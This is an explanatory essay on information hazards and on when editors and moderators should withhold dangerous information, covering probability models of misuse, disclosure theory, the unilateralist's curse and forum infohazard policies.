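# Whether to Discuss or Suppress Dangerous Information: Moderation Policies and the Evidence on Them

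## What dangerous information is and how its harm grows with its audience

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Information Hazards* (2011) and sorted these risks into about thirty types, with examples ranging from the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen to the ending of a film. Journal editors, forum moderators and the owners of websites and archives all have to decide what to do about these risks. They are all editors in a broad sense, since each decides what a publication carries. Suppression, also used broadly, is any decision that keeps information from some or all of the people who might otherwise see it, such as deleting a forum post, cutting two paragraphs from a paper or holding the paper back for a month.

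Bostrom's definition leaves out falsehoods. A false report that a carcinogenic drug is safe may kill people, but it is not an information hazard. The definition also requires only a risk of harm. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* explains that a paper on a dangerous-looking technology creates an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. In the discussion under that guide, its author adds that hazardous information may still be worth sharing if the benefits are large enough.

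### The types an editor meets

The most obvious type of dangerous information is detailed data. Bostrom's examples of a data hazard are a pathogen's genome and a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard needs no such detail. A well-prepared developer may need only the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, and can work out the rest. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to encourage others to try. An editor who cuts the methods section of a paper therefore removes data but leaves the idea, which may already be clear from the title.

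An attention hazard arises even when the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm must find a good method among many, and anyone who singles out a few potent ones shortens that search. The fact that information is already on the internet is therefore a weaker defence of publishing it than it seems.

Suppressing an idea can draw attention to it, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding it may infer that it is valuable. In *Can Knowledge Hurt You?*, Liu and Writer give the example of the Smyth report, a general account of the American atomic bomb project that its scientists published in 1945. The second public edition left out a few sentences from the first about an effect that had nearly stopped the reactors at Hanford from working. Soviet researchers noticed the omission and learnt from it that the effect was important.

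Some information harms the person who learns it. Spoilers are a mild case. Bostrom also describes a dying mother whose son has just been killed in a distant war. If the letter telling her arrives quickly, she will spend her last days in despair, but if it is late she will die in peace. In *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes keeping the word "infohazard" for cases like these, in which the hearer would say "Don't tell me that". He uses "exfohazard" for information that society would rather nobody knew, such as a cheap recipe for making nuclear weapons from household materials. The average person might still benefit from knowing such a recipe. Writers on biological security have kept Bostrom's wider sense, which covers both kinds, as in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018).

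Information that would hurt the reader needs different handling from information that the reader could misuse. People will usually cooperate in avoiding information that would hurt them, so a spoiler tag or a content warning prevents most of the harm. But a warning label helps people who want to misuse the information find it.

### How harm grows with the number of readers

How much harm one more reader adds depends on how the harm comes about. There are three patterns worth separating, though a single piece of information can follow more than one of them. (The formulas belong with the theory of withholding; the patterns are easy enough to put in words.)

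In the imitation pattern, which includes social media dares, every new reader or viewer adds about the same harm. *High-velocity trauma by social media*, an article on injuries in young people, describes the "Superman challenge", which emerged in Europe in December 2024. Adolescents throw a friend horizontally into the air to capture a flying pose, and the friend falls at high velocity if they fail to make the catch. Suppose, for illustration, that one viewer in 100,000 tries it. A million viewers then produce about ten attempts, and two million produce about twenty. An editor who halves the audience roughly halves the injuries, so suppression does some good even when some people still see the material. Bostrom classifies this kind of harm as a "role model hazard" and cites studies of copycat suicides after press reports.

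The single-misuser pattern is different, because one capable person is enough to cause most of the harm. Bostrom's everyday example is a burglar who knows where the money is and when the owners will be home. Once one burglar has read this and emptied the house, further readers add little harm. Suppose again that one reader in 100,000 is both able and willing to misuse the information. The chance that it has reached at least one such person is about 1% after 1,000 readers, 63% after 100,000, and over 99.9% after a million. An editor can therefore reduce the risk greatly by keeping the audience to a few hundred, but hardly at all by cutting it from two million to one million.

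The locations of rare animals come close to this pattern. *Do not publish* (Lindenmayer and Scheele, 2017) reports that poachers have targeted more than 20 newly described reptile species, with poaching documented within months of a species' description in a journal. A few determined collectors can empty a site, so the harm from poaching can level off quickly. Birdwatchers and sightseers also do damage when enough of them trample a patch of habitat, as the ecologist Ayesha Tulloch points out in the University of Sydney's *Should you share location data of threatened species?* (2018), and that harm can keep growing with the number of visitors.

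In the shared-defence pattern, harm falls as knowledge spreads, because potential victims learn too. Scams are a common example, since a swindler's script works best on someone who has never heard of it. In *Latest Research*, a discussion hosted by FINRA, the body that oversees American brokerage firms, Duygu Başaran Şahin cites a study of people whom scammers had targeted. Those who already knew of the type of scam were 80% less likely to lose money to "opportunity-based" scams, which promise a gain. The FINRA Foundation's *Does One Size Fit All?* (2022) also found that people who had heard of the specific scam were less likely to respond. These are comparisons between people, not experiments, and those who follow news about fraud may be more careful anyway. Still, the difference is large, and an editor who deleted descriptions of scams to avoid teaching swindlers would probably be helping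 them.

A case can also move from one pattern to another. During the COVID-19 pandemic, instructional videos on social media set off a wave of thefts of Hyundai and Kia cars that lacked an electronic immobiliser, a weakness found in about 8.3 million vehicles. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, linked the trend to at least 14 reported crashes and eight deaths. The thefts began as imitation, but they also pushed the manufacturers to write a software fix, which they began to install in February 2023. *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024), from the IIHS, an American insurers' research institute, reports that the fix cut theft rates by more than half. But the fix spread far more slowly than the videos, and by December 2023 only 30% of the eligible Hyundais and 28% of the eligible Kias in the institute's data had it.

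### Danger is one question, the effect of suppression another

How dangerous information is depends on what could happen if someone misused it. Suppressing it helps only if the outcome would be better than if the editor had published it, so the most dangerous information is not always the most useful to suppress. The ending of a novel is hardly dangerous at all, yet a spoiler tag prevents nearly all the harm with almost no inconvenience. A weapon design is extremely dangerous, but one more journal's refusal to print it may change nothing if every interested government already has it.

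In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) attribute this gap mainly to "counterfactual possession," meaning that would-be attackers would get the knowledge anyway. Attackers may discover it themselves, hear it from one another, or read it in someone else's publication. Shevlane and Dafoe think an editor should disregard the possibility that someone else will publish, because if every editor reasons this way, everyone publishes. It is better to ask which decision one would want the whole field to make.

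The attackers who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to apply the knowledge in it but not skilled enough to have found it themselves. Editors therefore need some idea of who the misusers are. Lewis and colleagues argue that editors can share easily discovered information widely when they expect a few highly sophisticated misusers, since those misusers probably have it already and everyone else benefits. Publicising even an easy discovery is risky if editors expect many unsophisticated misusers, because many of them would never have made it on their own.

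This difference is central to the argument over rare species. Lindenmayer and Scheele hold that for animals of high commercial value, withholding locations may be the only option. Andrew Lowe and three Australian colleagues, in an article carried by CSIRO, the country's national science agency, replied that there is little evidence that withholding stops determined collectors, who also learn locations from trade websites, pet clubs and social media. They add that more than 150 species in New South Wales have missed out on conservation funding because too little information about them exists. Lowe and colleagues accept that publishing can be dangerous, and mention the Chinese cave gecko, which vanished from the place of its discovery, potentially because poachers read the scientific literature. The two sides disagree about how much withholding locations protects a species. Neither article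 compares species whose locations scientists published with similar species whose locations they withheld, which would help settle the question.

The two camps disagree less in practice than the titles suggest. Lowe and colleagues want scientists to publish through secure databases, many of which hide the exact site from the public.

### What an editor can change

An editor who decides that some suppression is worthwhile has four things to adjust.

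- Content. Redaction means publishing the conclusions of a work while leaving out the details needed to repeat or exploit it. Tulloch suggests showing an animal's location only to within a 100-kilometre grid square, which tells a conservation planner something and a poacher very little. Redaction suits data hazards. It does little about an idea that the conclusions already contain.
- Timing. An editor can delay publication, as the Australian ecological database that Lowe and colleagues describe does with embargoes of up to two years. Delay helps if something useful happens in the meantime, such as a repair or a new law. Otherwise it only postpones the harm.
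- Distribution. A restricted channel lets only approved people read or discuss the material. The same database releases some records only once their legal owners agree. Müller (2006), in *Some Information Is Too Dangerous to Be on the Internet*, gives the reason for not going further and destroying such knowledge: society needs doctors who understand poisons and technicians who understand bombs.
- Existence on the site. An editor can refuse a submission or delete something already public. These two acts look alike but carry different risks. Refusal can happen quietly. Deletion comes after some people have read and perhaps copied the material, and Lewis and colleagues warn that a late, public quarrel over secrecy advertises the very thing at issue.

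Editors can also respond without suppressing anything. Bostrom thinks the best response is often to do nothing, because the benefits of information far outweigh the harms. If the danger comes from a half-truth, editors may be able to remedy it by publishing the other half. Tulloch thinks scientists should ask whether the threat is real and whether they could manage it in some other way before they hide anything.

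### Private editors and state censorship

People often call all of this censorship, though Müller records a narrower traditional meaning, which is a state's requirement that authors get its approval before they publish. A private editor has no such power, and a moderator who deletes a post decides for only one forum, so the poster can take it to another. A government can bind every publisher in its territory and punish those who disobey. Its tools include security classification and export controls, which the Dutch government tried to apply to research on bird flu. American policy since 1985 has been to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", so authors and journals decide whether to publish most science.

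The line between private moderation and state restriction is not always clear. In 2002 the German railway company Die Bahn tried to stop the spread of two magazine articles on how to sabotage train lines. Its lawyers asked Google, AltaVista and Yahoo to remove links to them, and the companies complied. That was a private choice, although Müller remarks that search engines have potentially enormous power to censor. Two internet providers in the Netherlands refused similar requests, but Die Bahn took them to court and won both cases, which made the restriction legally binding. States sometimes require disclosure instead. Lindenmayer and Scheele's research permits obliged them to upload their sightings of a rare lizard to public government databases. Soon afterwards trespassers came looking for it, upset the farmers who owned the land and damaged the rocky outcrops where it lived.

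The distinction affects what suppression can be expected to achieve. A private editor's decision to withhold information intrudes less on liberty, but it is also less effective, because other outlets can still publish the information. Neither kind of decision-maker is disinterested. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's observation that access to secrets is the chief source of power for many insiders. This gives outsiders some reason to doubt insiders who claim that information is dangerous.

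According to the EA Forum's *Information hazard*, how far to suppress hazardous information depends partly on moral views, such as whether knowledge is good in itself, and partly on what suppression would bring about. Evidence can help only with the second part, where the question is when suppression prevents more harm than it causes. The harm it causes includes defences that nobody builds, research that nobody can check, and the extra attention that a failed attempt attracts. Answering the question requires counting the misuses that followed a publication and estimating how many would have happened anyway.

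## When withholding reduces harm: the theoretical arguments

A small model helps with both estimates. Suppose N people read a dangerous post, and each has the same chance p of being both able and willing to misuse it. A given reader is then harmless with probability 1−p. If readers are independent of one another, all N are harmless with probability (1−p)^N, and the chance that at least one misuser has read the post is

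1−(1−p)^N

The table sets p at one in a million and compares this chance with harm by imitation, where the expected number of injuries is p times N.

| Readers so far | Chance of at least one misuser | Added by the next 10,000 readers | Expected imitators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.99 points | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.90 points | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.37 points | 1 |
| 3 million | 95% | 0.05 points | 3 |
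| 10 million | 99.995% | under 0.0001 points | 10 |

A hypothetical post will reach ten million people if nobody removes it. Deleting it after 10,000 people have read it cuts the chance that anyone misuses it from near certainty to 1%. Deleting it after three million have read it keeps it from the other seven million but lowers the chance by only five percentage points. If the post were instead a dare that one viewer in a million copies, deleting it after three million views would prevent seven of the ten expected injuries.

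The low expected benefit of late deletion depends on the editor not knowing who has read the post. If the editor knew that the first three million readers were all harmless, there would still be a 99.9% chance of a misuser among the other seven million, and deletion would be almost as valuable as on the first day. Editors can rarely know this, because an attacker may spend months planning. A long period without an attack is weak evidence that no misuser has read the post yet, or that p is smaller than the editor feared.

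Editors are unlikely to know p to within a factor of ten. Suppose an editor thinks p is equally likely to be one in 100,000, one in a million or one in ten million. Deletion after three million readers then lowers the chance of misuse by 14 points instead of five, because if p is small, much of the risk is still to come. So uncertainty about p is a reason not to give up on late deletion.

People who want to misuse information go looking for it, so they may be among the first thousand to read it. They may then pass it on, and Shevlane and Dafoe treat this sharing among attackers as something that multiplies the effect of any single discovery. Both behaviors make early secrecy more valuable and late secrecy less valuable. A restricted channel reduces the number of readers in the formula and, if the vetting is any good, also lowers p among them.

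### How long a secret lasts

Even an editor who withholds a finding on the first day cannot stop someone else from discovering it independently. Suppose this happens at a steady rate of r times per year. Withholding then keeps the finding secret for 1/r years on average, and the chance that nobody else has found it after t years is e^(−rt). If r is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the secret lasts two years on average, with a 61% chance of lasting at least one year and an 8% chance of lasting at least five. The real r must depend on how many capable people are working on related problems, and doubling their number should roughly double it.

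The value of the delay depends on how long a defence takes to build. At the same r, defenders who start at once will finish before any rediscovery 88% of the time if they need three months, but less than 1% of the time if they need ten years. Delay without any defence still has some value, since a weapon that arrives two years late can kill people for two fewer years, but the world ends up just as exposed to it. Consistent with this, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* reports that full disclosure of software flaws made attacks come earlier but left their total volume unchanged.

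The early history of the atomic bomb shows how little one person's silence can achieve. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that uranium fission released more neutrons than it took to trigger, which meant that a chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, recount that Rotblat first vowed to tell nobody. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, so his silence could have helped only as long as they all kept silent too. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project.

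*My Mental Model of Infohazards*, a post from the online AI safety community, presents an extreme version of this argument. It starts from the joke that two people can keep a secret if one of them is dead, and concludes that a secret is stable only if nobody, one person or everyone knows it. It adds that nothing can be very dangerous once everybody knows how it works. On this view, a secret shared by a few people protects nobody and only gives those few an advantage over everyone else. Anyone who learns of a hazard that someone else already knows about should therefore broadcast it, after some process of responsible disclosure with the local government.

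The joke exaggerates how fast secrets leak. Suppose each holder of a secret has a 2% chance per year of letting it out. Five holders will keep it for ten years on average, while 500 will keep it for about five weeks. Ten years may be long enough to build a vaccine factory. The post concedes that others may care more than its author does about the difference between "permanently stable" and "stable for a long time". The hydrogen bomb is a real example. According to Bostrom and colleagues, perhaps only four governments knew its mechanism until the late 1970s, and all had decided not to reveal it.

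The claim that universal knowledge is safe seems weaker still. It holds for scams, because people who know how a scam works can avoid it, but not for a pathogen with no vaccine, because knowing how to make the pathogen does not make anyone immune to it. A commenter on the post takes a more moderate position, separating hazards that people can mitigate from those they cannot. The commenter argues that a lone discoverer is not clever enough to tell which kind of hazard it is, and that responsible disclosure looks better than telling either nobody or everybody.

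### What defenders do with the information

Secrecy delays attackers, but defenders cannot use that time if the information is kept from them too. Publication can increase the number of attempted attacks while reducing the share that succeed, and multiplying the two gives the number of successful attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people would attack if the information stayed secret and half would succeed, which makes five successful attacks. Publication triples the attempts to thirty. If it also lets defenders cut the success rate to 10%, three attacks succeed and publishing was the right choice. If they can only cut the rate to 40%, twelve succeed, which is more than under secrecy.

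Shevlane and Dafoe set out what determines each of these numbers. The gain to attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they read research, and whether a publication contains everything they need or only one piece of a large project. Defensive knowledge can also help attackers, since the design of a detector teaches people how to evade it. The gain to defenders depends on whether they already knew of the problem. A warning about one hidden weakness among hundreds is therefore more valuable than a redundant warning about the one obvious way to misuse a technology. The gain also depends on how many more people will work on a solution, whether a solution exists, and how much money or effort it takes to spread.

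Nearly all of these factors favour publishing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it over the internet. New flaws also appear constantly and are fairly easy to find, so attackers are likely to discover them without help. In biology, there may be no comparable defence. HIV still has no vaccine, for example, and publishing knowledge of a virus loses much of its defensive value when defenders cannot use it to protect people. Shevlane and Dafoe think publishing may again be the better choice where an effective treatment can be developed reasonably soon.

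A case from 2003 shows that the difference is not really between computers and living things. A researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. There was no simple remedy short of giving up master keys, which are useful, and someone would have had to replace the locks building by building. Locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility, but he came from computer security, where people usually publish such findings. Both sides were following customs that made sense in their own trades.

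Nuclear engineering is the extreme case. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether anyone should have published research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s, and note that a centrifuge blueprint would not help anyone build a better bunker. If India and Pakistan had both received one, each would have been better able to destroy the other's cities but no better able to protect its own. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote for AI researchers, who were borrowing arguments for openness from computer security. They warn that uses of AI often exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which nobody can patch quickly. Their framework covers only security, so research that fails their test might still be worth publishing for its benefits to medicine or the economy.

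Defenders sometimes know about a weakness but prefer not to pay for the repair, and disclosure can help by embarrassing them. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, ask when a government should share information that terrorists could use, and give the example of commercial nuclear power plants. A series of public reports by the American government's audit office on weaknesses in the plants' defences played a key role in overcoming the industry's resistance to stricter standards. A private warning would have given the owners the same facts but put less pressure on them.

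Shapiro and Siegel distinguish such facts about a specific target from general data that an analyst could use to find new weaknesses. In 2003 a doctoral student, Sean Gorman, used public information to map the fibre-optic network of the United States and identify its choke points. Terrorists would presumably have wanted the map, but it also showed where firms depended on one another and how they could cheaply remove the danger. Officials may overlook such benefits because they are held responsible for attacks but not for missed improvements. In the article's survey of 186 American homeland-security officials, 67% reported that the use of "sensitive but unclassified" labels had grown since 2000.

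### Peter Swire's model

Computer security experts say that there is no security through obscurity, while a wartime slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) reconciles these conflicting slogans by asking how much disclosure helps attackers and, separately, how much it helps defenders. He uses the answers to distinguish four situations.

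| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure helps attackers a lot | Military: keep the secret | Information sharing: tell selected defenders |
| Disclosure helps attackers little | Public domain: secrecy achieves little | Open source: publish |

An army can keep secrets from outsiders because it knows who its defenders are and can order them to improve their defences. The makers of widely used software, however, have many users, can't reach only the honest ones, and can't make anyone install a repair. Swire argues that disclosure does more good under these conditions, since a public announcement may be the only way to reach everyone who needs it.

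Swire also explains that secrecy works best against a first attack and weakens as attacks are repeated. Soldiers who walk into an unmarked minefield cannot try again, but a hacker can test a firewall thousands of times with little effort and learn from every failure. The arithmetic is the same as for readers. If each attempt has a 1% chance of exposing a hidden trick, one attempt will probably fail, but a thousand attempts have a 99.996% chance of exposing it. Mass-market software and encryption methods face the same repeated attacks, so Swire expects obscurity to protect them poorly.

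The case for open source depends on attackers learning little that they do not already know. Swire compares this to the theory of efficient markets, in which share prices already reflect all available information. In practice, knowledge of flaws is spread unevenly among the public, criminals and closed groups of defenders, and may take a long time to pass from one group to another. Some secrets are also worth keeping even in an open system, such as the passwords that a published program checks.

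An editor can use Swire's table to choose how to handle a piece of information. Anything in the information-sharing corner should go through a restricted channel, because the same facts help both attackers and defenders a great deal, and the only way to favour defenders is to choose the audience. But to place a particular piece of information in the table, an editor has to estimate how much it helps each side, and editors will disagree about that.

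### When any one of many can publish

Disagreement among editors creates a problem even if they all mean well. Suppose ten editors receive the same paper, its publication would do more harm than good, and each editor has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The probability that all ten refuse it is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one publishes it. This is called the unilateralist's curse. The formula is the same as the one for readers, but applied to editors.

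Bostrom and colleagues derive the error rate from a model of judgement. An action has a true value V, and each person's estimate equals V plus a random error that averages zero. Each person acts if their estimate is positive. If V is one standard deviation of the error below zero, one person will wrongly act about 16% of the time, and with four people the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The action happens whenever the highest estimate is positive, and the highest estimate tends to be further above V the more people make estimates. Auctions have a similar "winner's curse", because the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win and overpay.

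For editors who think alike, 65% is an upper limit. If all ten read the same expert report and rely on it completely, they will all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of wrongful release goes back to 10%. For real editors, the chance lies somewhere between these figures. It also depends on how many people hold this particular information and could release it, rather than on the number of journals in the field.

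The most natural remedy is to talk first to the others who hold the information. This pools what they know, but they may not be able to find one another, and discussing dangerous information may itself leak it. People also keep disagreeing after hearing all the same facts.

An editor who cannot consult anyone can still set a higher threshold for publishing. Being the only person willing to publish is evidence against publishing, and a careful editor can allow for this in advance, much as experienced bidders bid below their own estimates. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold for a case where true values and errors both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A lone judge should act on any positive estimate, while two judges should each require an estimate above 0.54, and four should each require an estimate above 1. Bostrom and colleagues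 doubt that people can make such calculations reliably in practice, when the value of a publication does not come as a number.

The remaining approach is to let someone else decide, even if one still disagrees. Bostrom and colleagues show that an arbitrary rule would help. If only the tallest person may act, the decision again depends on just one estimate, so there is no bias towards release. More acceptable rules include following existing institutions or holding a vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

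In the ten-editor example, voting can greatly reduce the chance of a wrongful release. The chance falls from 65% to 26% if release requires two editors to agree instead of one, to 7% with three, and to about one in 7,000 with a majority of six. These figures again treat the editors' errors as independent. Most of the reduction comes from requiring a second and third editor, and asking one or two colleagues to agree is much easier than organising a vote of the whole field.

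Any rule that makes release harder can also block papers that ought to appear. If publication needs all ten editors to agree, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a harmless paper, then about 65% of harmless papers are rejected. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse and compare it to vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. The same problem arises on a forum where any one of ten moderators can delete a post, because the most fearful moderator decides what stays up. Material deleted there may still reach the rest of the world if the most optimistic editor elsewhere chooses to publish it.

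### Whether the curse is really a curse

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history might not have gone better if everyone had deferred to the group. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers and revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought a leak would do more harm than good, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues offer several answers. People may remember the successful rebels and forget the ones who failed. The vote could include the public, which had an interest in the war. And past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did some good by offsetting that deference.

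*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that such deference persists. People conform by reflex, stay loyal to their group and fear for their funding or their freedom, so a principle calling for more conformity adds to a pressure that is already too strong. The post cites Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman as people whose unilateral acts did great good. It grants that weapons technology calls for caution, but holds that people understand those dangers well enough without a general rule against acting alone.

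A commenter under the post gives a reply that seems better. The curse arises among people who want the same thing and differ only in their estimates. Many of those who chose not to leak the Pentagon Papers had taken part in what the papers revealed, so their refusal was poor evidence about the common good. Similarly, editors should give little weight to a colleague whose reputation depends on the decision, whichever way that colleague votes. Another commenter suggests that people should form their judgements alone but act as a group, which would preserve the independence that makes a vote informative.

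Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing exists to catch them. Armstrong would reserve the extra caution for new technologies, poorly regulated areas and small chances of enormous harm. He puts research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in the last group, because ordinary scientific review did not develop to handle such risks.

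Once a dangerous method is published, no later stage of testing can stop its release, and nobody can recall it from people who have copied it. A regulator, by comparison, can still refuse to license a drug after it has been tested. Withholding is easier to undo, because an editor who holds back a paper today can usually publish it next year. This difference is a good reason for an editor to consult others before publishing a dangerous method, but not for treating every disputed paper the same way.

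### Arguments against withholding

The practice of withholding may do harm that isn't visible in any single case. Bostrom calls information a "norm hazard" if it disrupts the shared expectations a social norm depends on. If people see researchers and editors make convenient exceptions to truthful reporting, they may stop expecting the truth from them, and others may feel free to make their own exceptions. Bostrom thinks this is perhaps the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry, and notes that the reason is itself an information hazard.

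How much weight this deserves depends on the kind of exception. Bostrom also lists many exceptions that people already accept, such as trade secrets, the anonymity of patients and reviewers, and keeping jurors away from material that could prejudice them. These have not destroyed general trust in research or courts, probably because everyone knows about them beforehand. An editor who announces a narrow rule and follows it strains the norm less than one who quietly deletes whatever seems alarming at the time.

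In *When to Suppress Speech*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2025) makes a broader case against private suppression. He focuses on political opinions, where he thinks people who suppress their opponents are quite likely to be wrong themselves. Suppression also persuades no one. People whose views an institution excludes come to distrust it and move to other sources, and both sides grow more extreme. Powerful members of an organisation learn to use the same tools against any idea they would rather not debate. Because the rules are vague, cautious people avoid whole subjects that nobody meant to forbid.

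Only some of these arguments apply to dangerous facts. Political bias is unlikely to affect judgments about whether a genome is correct, but editors can easily misjudge how dangerous it is to print. People will still leave a forum that deletes their posts, as Huemer predicts, and they may discuss the same material somewhere with fewer precautions. The effect on neighbouring subjects seems the most serious harm. A biologist who is unsure what the rule prohibits may drop a harmless project, and the editor will not learn that the rule was too broad because the paper is never submitted.

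Huemer makes an exception for lies about objective facts, such as the QAnon conspiracy theory, because banning them loses nothing of value. Information hazards are true, so this exception doesn't cover them. Banning a true and useful fact always loses something, and the editor has to show that the ban is worth the loss. Commenters on Huemer's post object that a blog owner who bans people is only managing a private space, and that a small organisation can hardly stop anyone from being heard.

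### What distrustful readers can undo

In *Robust Content Moderation* (2026), the economists Scott Kominers and Jesse Shapiro model a moderator whom readers may not trust. (Jacob Shapiro, of the terrorism paper, is a different person.) A sender tries to tell a reader something about the state of the world. The moderator can pass the message on, block it, flag it as false or secretly change it, but cannot control what the reader then does. Kominers and Shapiro call a policy robustly effective if it changes the outcome in a way that no change in the reader's behaviour could reverse.

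They show that a policy can achieve this only by removing information, in an exact sense. Write σ for the way the sender's signals depend on the truth, μ₀ for the rule that passes them on unmoderated, and μ for the moderator's policy. The policy removes information if no procedure Γ, even one with some randomness in it, can turn the moderated messages back into the unmoderated ones. In symbols, there is no Γ for which

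μ₀∘σ = Γ∘μ∘σ

Selective blocking can fail this test. Suppose only one of several possible weapon designs works, and the sender always posts that one. If the moderator blocks the post only when it describes design A, readers can infer from the block notice that design A works. A moderator who removes all such instructions, whichever design they describe, doesn't reveal which one works.

Warning labels fail it too, because readers can still see the original message. Whether a label works depends on what readers believe about the moderator. Kominers and Shapiro prove that, under a technical condition, for any policy that does not remove information, some belief about the moderator would make a reader both willing and able to restore the original outcome. Roughly, this is the belief that the moderator's choices reflect bias or error rather than the truth. The proof shows that such a belief is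 possible, but not that many readers hold it, so a trusted moderator may still achieve a great deal with labels.

This partly supports suppressing dangerous facts. Deleting real instructions works even if readers distrust whoever deleted them, because they still lack the missing steps. Kominers and Shapiro also observe that some of the earliest and most durable social media policies remove information, while some later policies that did not remove any were short-lived. That fits the theory, though platforms drop policies for many other reasons.

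If the reader can turn to other senders, robust suppression requires the moderator to remove the information from every signal that anyone could send, including one in cipher. A single forum cannot do that. But the result assumes a reader who has access to all of these signals, and a real person may give up after ten minutes of searching. Suppression that is not robust in this sense may therefore still stop impulsive or unskilled misusers, though it is unlikely to stop determined ones.

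Removing information also prevents its good uses. Kominers and Shapiro give the example of information that can be used to make both bombs and helpful fertiliser, where any policy that reliably prevents the bombs must also prevent some of the fertiliser. An editor can avoid this only when the harmful use needs a detail that the good use does not.

### Public strategy and closed technical detail

Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, who write about risks of global catastrophe, propose discussing strategy openly and keeping dangerous technical knowledge closed, a division they think is often possible. Defenders need a full list of the risks to decide which deserve money and attention, and they cannot compare risks that separate groups keep secret. An attacker needs the technical means to cause only one catastrophe, so open discussion of the list should help defenders more than attackers.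 Turchin and Denkenberger would judge any public statement by how much it raises humanity's chance of survival through better preparation, minus how much it raises the chance of catastrophe by informing bad actors.

They give biological risks as an example. They believe that too little discussion of these risks leads people to underestimate them and researchers to publish hazardous technical details. If so, more discussion of the general danger would reduce publication of those details. They also argue that the genomes of pandemic flu viruses are already public, so it is difficult to make matters much worse.

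Attention hazards weaken that last argument, because a typical criminal may never find what is already public unless someone points it out. Idea hazards also make strategy and detail harder to separate than the proposal requires. A public essay that says "nobody is paying attention to this technology" contains no technical detail, but an attacker can learn from it where to look.

Writing privately may achieve much of the benefit of a public essay. Few people set strategy in biosecurity, and most of them know one another, so someone with a worrying idea can write to them directly at much less risk. However, a private letter cannot reach a useful person whom the writer has never heard of, or put pressure on an official who would rather ignore the idea.

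## How written policies draw the boundary and who decides

An editor who handles hundreds of submissions needs a predictable procedure, and authors want to know beforehand what the editor will refuse. A written policy can meet both needs. Such policies differ mainly in what triggers a restriction, how many levels of restriction they contain, who decides, and how a restriction ends or can be appealed. Some of the policies below bind moderators and employees, while others are still proposals. The documents contain arguments for the policies but no evidence that they have prevented harm.

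### What triggers a restriction

LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, has gone through several sets of rules. In 2010 its moderators banned a topic they considered hazardous, and members then argued over what a public policy should look like. One member proposed a tiered policy. Nobody would post anything dangerous merely to write down, such as a link to an extremist website or the working code of a sentient AI, or any idea that would harm readers if widely shared assumptions were true. If the poster was unsure, a small group of volunteers would discuss the idea until they had settled how obvious the harm was. An idea that would harm only readers with particular beliefs would be hidden behind a test.

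Apart from the extremist link and the code, this policy covers information that harms the person who learns it, so it does little to guard against a reader who wants to harm someone else.

Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, later wrote a deletion policy with a clause on information hazards. The clause excluded "mental health reasons", so one reader concluded that it did not cover the topic from 2010. That topic was still covered by another clause, which let moderators delete any topic they had asked people to stop discussing. A critic said this second clause was at least unambiguous but made the others more or less redundant.

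Yudkowsky also supported the policy with a doubtful example. He cited an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* whose flashing lights sent 685 Japanese children to hospital, and wrote that most of them had seen the flashes in news reports about the episode. Readers found an account in which 618 children had reached hospital within about 40 minutes of the broadcast, before the evening news replayed the sequence. The replays did make more children ill, but nobody knows how many.

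Ben Pace (2020) describes a much narrower trigger for suppression in *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong's Infohazard Policies*. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a user asked Pace, then an administrator of the site, to delete a post criticising the CDC, the American public health agency. He thought it should stay up. He knew of only two classes of information that everyone working on catastrophic biological risks agreed on suppressing. One was designs, even rough ones, for pathogens that could kill millions of people. The other was weaknesses in systems that adversaries could attack at the time of writing.

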